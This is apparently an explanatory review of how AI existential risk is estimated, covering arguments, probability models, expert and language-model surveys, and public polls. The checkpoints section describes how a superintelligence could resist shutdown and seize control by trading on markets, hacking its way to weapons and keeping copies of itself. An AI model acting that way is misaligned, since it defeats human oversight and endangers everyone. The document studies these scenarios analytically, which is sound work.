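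2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find this largely unsupported. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than fear of extinction does. As evidence that politicians still deal with present harms, they point out that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed California laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The veto is weaker evidence now, because Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. But a governor who signs both kinds of law fits their broader point, that attention to one danger need not come at the expense of another. They accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased text from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction. (Other researchers have tested the distraction claim with experiments.)

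The argument from human frailty is close to the tool view:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If so, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues object that several careful research teams, working separately, might produce results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could count the lack of coordination as a human failing too, but then every harm from any technology would be due to human failings, and the premise would be true but uninformative. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

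According to the checkpoints argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had made a series of mistakes. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, let it access terrible weapons and then fail to switch it off. They could stop at each point, and the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one.

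Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons and keep copies of itself in many places. They think the checkpoint before anyone builds one is more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and cooperate. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit where one of the paper's authors works, called for in 2023. Cooperation has looked somewhat more likely since several company leaders backed a slowdown in September 2026, though none of them can impose one on the others.

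The conclusion about the later checkpoints follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. If the AI greatly exceeds people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it can get past nearly any obstacle that people control. A system that was very good at chemistry but poor at persuasion might get past very few. Critics who expect AI to improve unevenly over decades have systems like this in mind, and the objection doesn't rebut their view.

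### Four ways to survive

Most analyses of the risk describe how AI could destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive, and give four answers:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
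- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues see a serious difficulty with each of four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Recent progress and investment make a technical plateau less likely, and a ban would require countries that are racing one another to agree. Alignment is difficult because people and AI may compete for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

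Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. One of their imaginary forecasters gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. Each figure assumes that the ones before it have failed. The chance of doom is then:

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.216

That is 21.6%. A forecaster who gives each story a 50% chance gets 6.25%, one who gives each 90% gets 0.01%, and one who gives each 10% gets 66%.

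This last pair's chances of doom differ by a factor of 6,561. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give 6,561 as the ratio between the chances of survival.

Under this method, optimists have to explain what they are relying on. Someone who is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will happen must still be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the risk at or below 5%. People who rely on different stories also have reason to act differently. Those who rely on oversight should try to prevent every accident, while those who hope for a ban should be ready to use an accident to win support for one.

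Carlsmith's list of steps toward catastrophe can understate the risk if it leaves out other routes to disaster. Dung pointed out that a list of survival stories, such as the one in *AI Survival Stories*, can overstate the risk if it leaves out other ways to survive. Dung suggested one missing story, in which aligned AI systems keep the misaligned ones in check. If that story had a 30% chance of saving humanity after everything else had failed, the 21.6% risk estimate would fall to about 15%.

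In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will miss a party, where few reasons remain after illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter. The comparison favors their method because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has experience of surviving superintelligence.

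Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that a technical plateau would not prevent accumulative risk, where weaker AI gradually makes society fragile. The estimate could therefore be too low, because the calculation treats any one successful story as enough to prevent doom. Suppose a forecaster gives a technical plateau an 80% chance and each of the other three stories 50%. The calculation then puts the chance of doom at 2.5%. If weaker AI has a 10% chance of causing a slow, permanent collapse even with a plateau, that adds 8 percentage points, for a total of 10.5%.

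Cappelen and colleagues answer that if weaker AI destroyed humanity over several centuries, they would not count that as a technical plateau. This fixes the arithmetic but makes the category harder to use, because a forecaster estimating the chance of a plateau now has to judge both the limits of the science and how well society would cope with the AI it already has.

Vredenburgh would extend the original definition to include a future in which people survive but competition with AI makes their lives miserable. Cappelen and colleagues regard such definitions as tools that researchers can choose to suit their purpose. They also doubt Vredenburgh's scenario is likely, because an AI that took enough resources to leave people at subsistence would probably take the rest.

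### Fitting probabilities to named experts

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split doom into four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned when it does.
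- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first is unable to correct them when circumstances change.

There are two routes to doom, one through goals that are bad from the beginning and one through goals that become bad later:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The two economists then chose values that roughly reproduce the p(doom) figures of well-known people. They stress that the values are their own illustrations, not the experts' views. The last column here is p₁ times p₂, the chance that AI takes over, for better or worse.

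| Fitted to | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Any takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 95% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 63% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 30% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 25% |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 80% |
| Yann LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

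The rows for Amodei and Bengio have almost the same p(doom), but the probabilities behind it differ. In Amodei's row, transformative AI is certain to arrive but people will probably keep control of it, while in Bengio's every step has a 50% chance.

The "Musk" row changes most with the definition of harm. Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible, but they count it as doom only if the AI's goals are or become bad for people. For someone who considers permanently losing control a catastrophe in itself, the last column applies, and the "Musk" figure rises from 15% to 80%, well above Hinton's, even though the predicted events are the same.

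The table can't show what these people believe, because many sets of four values give the same total. For example, p(doom) is also 20% if AI is certain to arrive, has a 20% chance of taking over and is certain to be misaligned. The published figures also estimate different things. Growiec and Prettner took them from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, and the 50% used for Hinton is far above the 10–20% that Axios reported.

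The model is mainly meant to work out how much risk is worth accepting in return for faster economic growth. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a small chance of doom justifies spending heavily on safety, because under realistic assumptions extra wealth improves people's lives less and less and can't make up for extinction. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, it may be better not to build transformative AI. The opposite conclusion holds only if well-being can keep rising without limit as people get richer. This result doesn't depend on getting any expert's figure right.

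In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think governments should prepare for advanced AI the way military planners prepare for a disastrous attack, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also reviewed forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, in a report that language models mostly drafted and people directed and checked. They found that different definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

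### Asking AI models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports AI models' answers to a survey question about existential risk that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. The models' average answer was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers answered between 0% and 70%. The models named rogue AI as the main cause in 88% of their answers.

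This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. AI models learn from much of the same text, so hundreds of similar answers count for far less than hundreds of independent opinions. The agreement may reflect which scenario people write about most, more than the risk itself. It does show that a method can remove most of the disagreement from its results without resolving any of it.

### How assumptions shape the map

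The four main methods start from different ideas of what the danger is.

| Method | Harm | AI agency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review (Bareis and colleagues) | Whatever each paper fears, though the reviewers give priority to present harms | An assumption to question | No fixed period |
| Argument reconstruction (Swoboda and colleagues) | Mainly extinction | A superintelligence can plan, deceive and resist | Before or after superintelligence, with no dates |
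| Survival stories (Cappelen and colleagues) | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of personal autonomy | AI may pursue its own goals or help people who misuse it | A few thousand years |
| Component probabilities (Growiec and Prettner) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment after a takeover | Transformative AI is highly agentic | A chosen period, left open |

The largest gap in the table of experts comes mostly from agency. Changing only p₂ in Yudkowsky's row, from 1 to 0.01, lowers p(doom) from 95% to about 1%. Growiec and Prettner leave out misuse and accidents, and say the total risk is therefore higher than their model shows. They cite a study by Field that found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low p(doom), and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. Leaving out misuse and accidents affects some people's estimates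 more than others. Someone who holds the tool view might see a 10% chance that terrorists use AI to end civilization, and the model would still put that person near zero. A model that counts only takeovers would separate the two camps even if both expected the same amount of harm. *AI Survival Stories* would not, because its technical plateau must also rule out AI powerful enough for terrorists to destroy humanity with.

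Changing the time horizon can move a person from one camp to another. The forecaster with a 21.6% chance of doom gives a technical plateau only a 10% chance, because a few thousand years is a long time for science to stay stuck. Suppose the same person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will not be extremely powerful by 2040. With the other three figures unchanged, the chance of doom from AI built by then is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 4.8%. The person's main reason for expecting to avoid doom changes from alignment over thousands of years to the difficulty of the science before 2040.

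The definition of harm determines how to classify the machine-run world of 2070. Cappelen and colleagues explicitly exclude mere loss of political control from their definition, so they count humanity as surviving as long as people can still make meaningful choices in their own lives. For Growiec and Prettner, this world could even be the best outcome, if the AI's goals are good and stay good. It falls outside what Swoboda and colleagues mainly mean by existential risk because it isn't extinction. All three methods can therefore classify as safe a world that someone who considers the permanent loss of self-government a catastrophe would not.

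## What surveys of experts measure

Growiec and Prettner had to guess the probabilities behind each expert's p(doom). Survey researchers can ask experts for these directly, but the answers depend on how the question describes the harm, its cause and its time frame. One large survey tested this by giving similar people different versions of the same question.

### Three versions of one question

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, each participant received one of three versions of a question about existential risk, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the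 deadline differed. The medians and means below come from an earlier version of the paper (2024).

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | People asked | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

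The version that names loss of control got the highest answers, although it describes a narrower risk. AI advances could end humanity through loss of control, but also in other ways, such as by helping terrorists design a virus. A consistent person therefore can't give loss of control a higher probability than AI advances in general.

Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have produced groups with similar views, so the second group's answers should have been no higher than the first's. With this many respondents, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points between the means, but the actual gap was 3.2. The same two versions also had medians of 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

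The medians make the inconsistency look larger than it is. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%. That share was 47% for the first version and 51% for the second. The mean rose by only about a fifth.

The specific story may have seemed more likely than the general claim because it is easier to imagine, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have misread the second version as a question about how likely extinction would be if people had already lost control.

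Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean estimate only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Taken literally, these estimates put about nine-tenths of the risk in the next century. But respondents who saw no deadline may have been thinking of the next few decades anyway.

In a fourth question, all participants had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The mean should have been higher than 16.2%, since "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and the question excluded futures in which AI never becomes that capable. Having to set aside some probability for good outcomes probably lowered people's answers for the worst one.

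### A 69-year gap between tasks and jobs

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047 and full automation of labor by 2116.

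Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider only what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Yet the gap between the two forecasts also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people answered differently about tasks and occupations. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to make predictions for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles. The 2024 version adds that some people may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or may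 have ignored the instruction about adoption.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Participants gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible within 17 years when asked to name the year, but within 34 years when asked to give probabilities for fixed years.

This gap can carry over into forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose the danger comes when machines overtake people, and that transition has a 20% chance of going wrong. The risk then reaches 10% by 2047 if the transition is defined as high-level machine intelligence, but not until 2116 if it is defined as full automation of labor.

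### Who answered, and did the questions lead them?

Several researchers criticized the AI Impacts survey in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and he objected that some required him to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited people from the main AI ethics conferences.

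Van Erven's objection is reasonable, but specifying a cause might not lower the estimates, since they were higher in the version that named loss of control. A detailed scenario with dates and capabilities might have lowered them, but AI Impacts didn't test one.

Critics have also questioned the survey's low response rate of 15%. Grace defended the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a response rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few unconcerned people could have quit when they saw the questions about extinction.

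Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to use the survey to spread a warning, yet their median estimate was also 5%. Grace acknowledges other kinds of bias. Women were less likely than men to respond and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so better representation would have raised the overall figure. The views of the 85% who did not respond remain unknown, but this evidence makes it unlikely that worried researchers dominated the survey.

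Grace concedes that experts' answers are often inconsistent when the wording changes, and that it isn't clear which outcomes they had in mind. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, someone who gives extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment another 4% answers 5%, the same as someone who gives extinction 5% and disempowerment nothing. Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes. According to Scientific American, however, headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

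Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". AI Impacts had apparently not published them by early December 2026, so its latest published figures are from 2023.

### Asking what worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 survey responses from AI researchers, collected in the summer of 2024, and seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and making them estimate the probability of extinction. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal"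 technology.

The two results are compatible because what worries researchers most is a separate question from how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Participants in the AI Impacts survey were also most concerned about false information when they rated 11 possible problems. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance doesn't think of AI as just another technology, even if another problem worries them more.

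The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues grouped the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) in separate categories from existential risk. Someone who defines existential risk broadly might add all three figures and get up to 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation. The true total may be lower, because one answer could belong to as many as three categories, and some worries about control have nothing to do with existential risk.

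This survey also had a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while Grace reports 4%, counting only the responses included in the analysis.

Surveys also ask AI researchers what should happen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of those who answered a related question for AI Impacts said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Someone might want to slow AI down to protect jobs, so neither figure shows how likely researchers think extinction is.

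### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents said how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew various technical terms.

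Field found that experts' beliefs tended to cluster into two views. In the "AI as controllable tool" view, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

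The two views are tendencies more than separate camps. Field's diagram of them includes correlations as weak as 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. He reports that 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. They may think the risk is smaller than many people claim but still large enough to study.

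Respondents who held the tool view were less familiar with ideas from AI safety. Most respondents (63%) had either never heard of the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it, though the concept is central to the power-seeking argument. Field suggests that better communication about AI safety should begin with such concepts.

Learning the concepts would reduce the disagreement only if it makes people more concerned, and a correlation can't show whether the learning or the concern came first. People who already worry may be more likely to read the arguments, while someone who thinks AI is a tool has little reason to study how it might seek power. A third factor could also produce both, such as working with people who often talk about AI risk. Field's recruitment may also have strengthened the correlation, because he included safety researchers for their work, and most of them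 came from a fellowship on AI safety. These researchers know the terms and worry about the risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts and paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Unlike AI Impacts, it asked separately about catastrophe, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Permanent disempowerment without mass death counted as neither.

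The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined by 2100:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times theirs for extinction. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. If the survey had covered only catastrophe, the two groups would have appeared much closer together.

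The superforecasters and the experts differed most over AI. According to Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts on AI put it at 3%. The experts' figure covers only extinction, yet it is close to the 5% from the AI Impacts survey. But the two groups of experts are hard to compare. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

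People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. This suggests that people's general outlook affects their estimates, whatever they think about AI in particular. Few people changed their minds, and the same was true in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

In a separate survey of college graduates, estimates of extinction from AI depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the institute gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the estimates were nearly a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Nobody knows how strongly this affects experts. Grace doubts that it explains AI Impacts' median, because a person who meant 0.0001% but wanted to give a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

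By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-range forecasts. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' record is therefore no longer a good reason to prefer their estimate of AI risk. The results don't favor the experts' estimate either, since accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100. But both groups might now give higher estimates if they agree with LEAP's experts that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

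### People who already worry

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers had invited people who work on existential risk, so a high figure is unsurprising.

The question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and every other cause. Not every respondent regarded disempowerment as a catastrophe. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The median of 25% is therefore not these leaders' median estimate of existential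 risk from AI.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found an even higher figure at Harvard in March 2026. They surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answer questions from Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterward.

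Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the first AI Impacts version, where the median was 5%, but told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This condition can raise answers a lot. The audience also chose from seven ranges rather than writing a number, and people who are unsure often choose the middle option, which was 40–60%. But the biggest difference is probably that the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

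The event also bears on Field's correlation. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly different estimates. Afterward, those who had known only a little raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Hearing the arguments seems to have made newcomers more worried, at least immediately afterward, but greater knowledge did not go with greater worry in this audience.

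The 241 language models whose answers averaged about 10% in November 2026 also answered the first AI Impacts version. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, which is another sign that the answers were not independent.

### The surveys side by side

| Who was asked | Harm | Cause | Time horizon | Result |
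|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI advances | None | Median 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Loss of control over AI | None | Median 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI advances | 100 years | Median 5% |
| 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | Whatever worries them most | Anything to do with AI | None | About 3% named existential risk |
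| 111 AI experts (published 2025) | "Catastrophic risks", undefined | Advanced AI | None | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction | AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
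| 89 people at a Harvard event, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI advances, if companies are largely unimpeded | None | Median 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI advances | None | Median 10% |

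## What polls of the public measure

In a September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In another poll that month, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The matching figures are a coincidence, since someone worried only about fraud or lost jobs could share the second concern but not the first. As with surveys of experts, the answers depend on which harm the question is about. Polls of the public are even harder to interpret because most of them ask about feelings instead of probabilities.

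### The polls of autumn 2026

The figure about human survival comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports the figure about companies, which comes from a poll by Reuters and Ipsos. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers a poll that the firm Public First conducted for Politico. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.

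| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How large the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 US adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't |
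| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | US adults | How important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% say extremely or very important |

None of these questions, as reported, has a time horizon, although an older poll suggests that the choice of one affects answers a lot. On 14 April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction. About 9% thought this was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

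### Why none of these answers is a probability

Concern depends on how likely people think a disaster is, how bad it would be and how much they think about it. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may be very concerned because it would kill their children, while someone who gives it 30% but expects it centuries from now may not be concerned at all. Quinnipiac's wording also covers threats that people would almost certainly overcome, because AI could still "potentially threaten" human survival in those cases. The poll is therefore consistent with very different estimates of the risk. If the 73% who are concerned give extinction an average chance of 1%, and everyone else gives it zero, the public's average is 0.7%. If the concerned people give it 30%, the average is about 22%.

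People use "likely" loosely, even though it sounds closer to a probability. In an earlier YouGov survey, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Some respondents may have meant only that they could imagine it happening. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) instead asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose AI and 2% chose an alien invasion, while 55% chose nuclear war. The two results are compatible because someone can think AI is somewhat likely to end humanity and still think three other causes are more likely.

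The answers in the Politico poll mix probability with severity. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but a "significant" risk can be either probable or serious. Most people would call a 1% chance that their plane will crash a significant risk. The median answer was "moderate", which doesn't correspond to a specific probability. If everyone who answered "almost certain" meant at least 90%, the public's average estimate would be at least 15% even if nobody else saw any risk. However, some of those respondents may have meant that they were almost certain a risk exists.

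Pollsters have to ask people for a probability to learn what probability they have in mind. LEAP asked the public and experts for the chance of its smaller disaster, and the public's figure was little more than half the median expert's. Numerical estimates can also depend on the format of the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that college graduates gave far lower estimates of extinction as odds than as percentages.

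### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different versions of its question, so it could measure how the wording affected their answers. Comparing separate polls of the public is less reliable because different people answered each one, but some of the gaps between results are large.

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the top two answers. When Rethink Priorities ran its poll eleven days later, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, which leaves at most 28% who worried more. Extinction would be one of those effects, so read literally, the polls show more people concerned about extinction than about all of AI's negative effects together. The wording may explain this, because "worry" suggests something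 that is often on a person's mind, whereas people can decide that they are "concerned" about a possibility when a pollster first mentions it.

In the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a commenter suspected that YouGov's wording biased the answers. Another comment compared such results to a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, even though support for European green parties had not surged. People may sincerely agree with an alarming statement without changing how they vote.

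Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Only 39% told Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good, probably in large part because Gallup also let people say it does equal amounts of both, which 52% chose. Some of the difference may also be because Gallup asked about AI in general.

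People also give different answers about AI's risk to themselves and its risk to society. In a 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% called it that risky for themselves. Extinction in the near future would kill the respondents too, so many of those who saw a high risk only for society must have had in mind a lesser harm or a disaster after their own deaths.

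### What "destroy humanity" may mean

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) treated the Politico poll as a question about extinction and summed up the fear as "our species is toast". Some respondents probably understood it that way, but others may have been thinking of a collapse of civilization or a future like the machine-run world of 2070. "Humanity" can also mean the qualities that make people humane, which someone might think chatbots are already destroying. YouGov's wording, "end of the human race on Earth", is less open to these other readings.

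The AP-NORC question concerns control, so it is closer to the fear of disempowerment. But people can want the government to keep AI under human control without believing that humans are likely to lose control. Similarly, most people think it is very important to keep nuclear weapons secure, even if they doubt that anyone will steal one.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% were more concerned about humans using AI, and 33% about autonomous agents. This question comes closest of any in these polls to the dispute between the tool view and the agent view, but it measures only which danger seems worse. Someone deeply worried about both had to choose one, so the 33% is compatible with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on 18 September that most Americans worry AI will act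 on its own to harm people. The Quinnipiac question was also about harm to humanity in general, so it doesn't show how many of the 73% who are concerned about human survival expect the threat to come from AI agents.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Part of the distraction argument that Swoboda and colleagues examined is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

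Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect participants' answers. One group read five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

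The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
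| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

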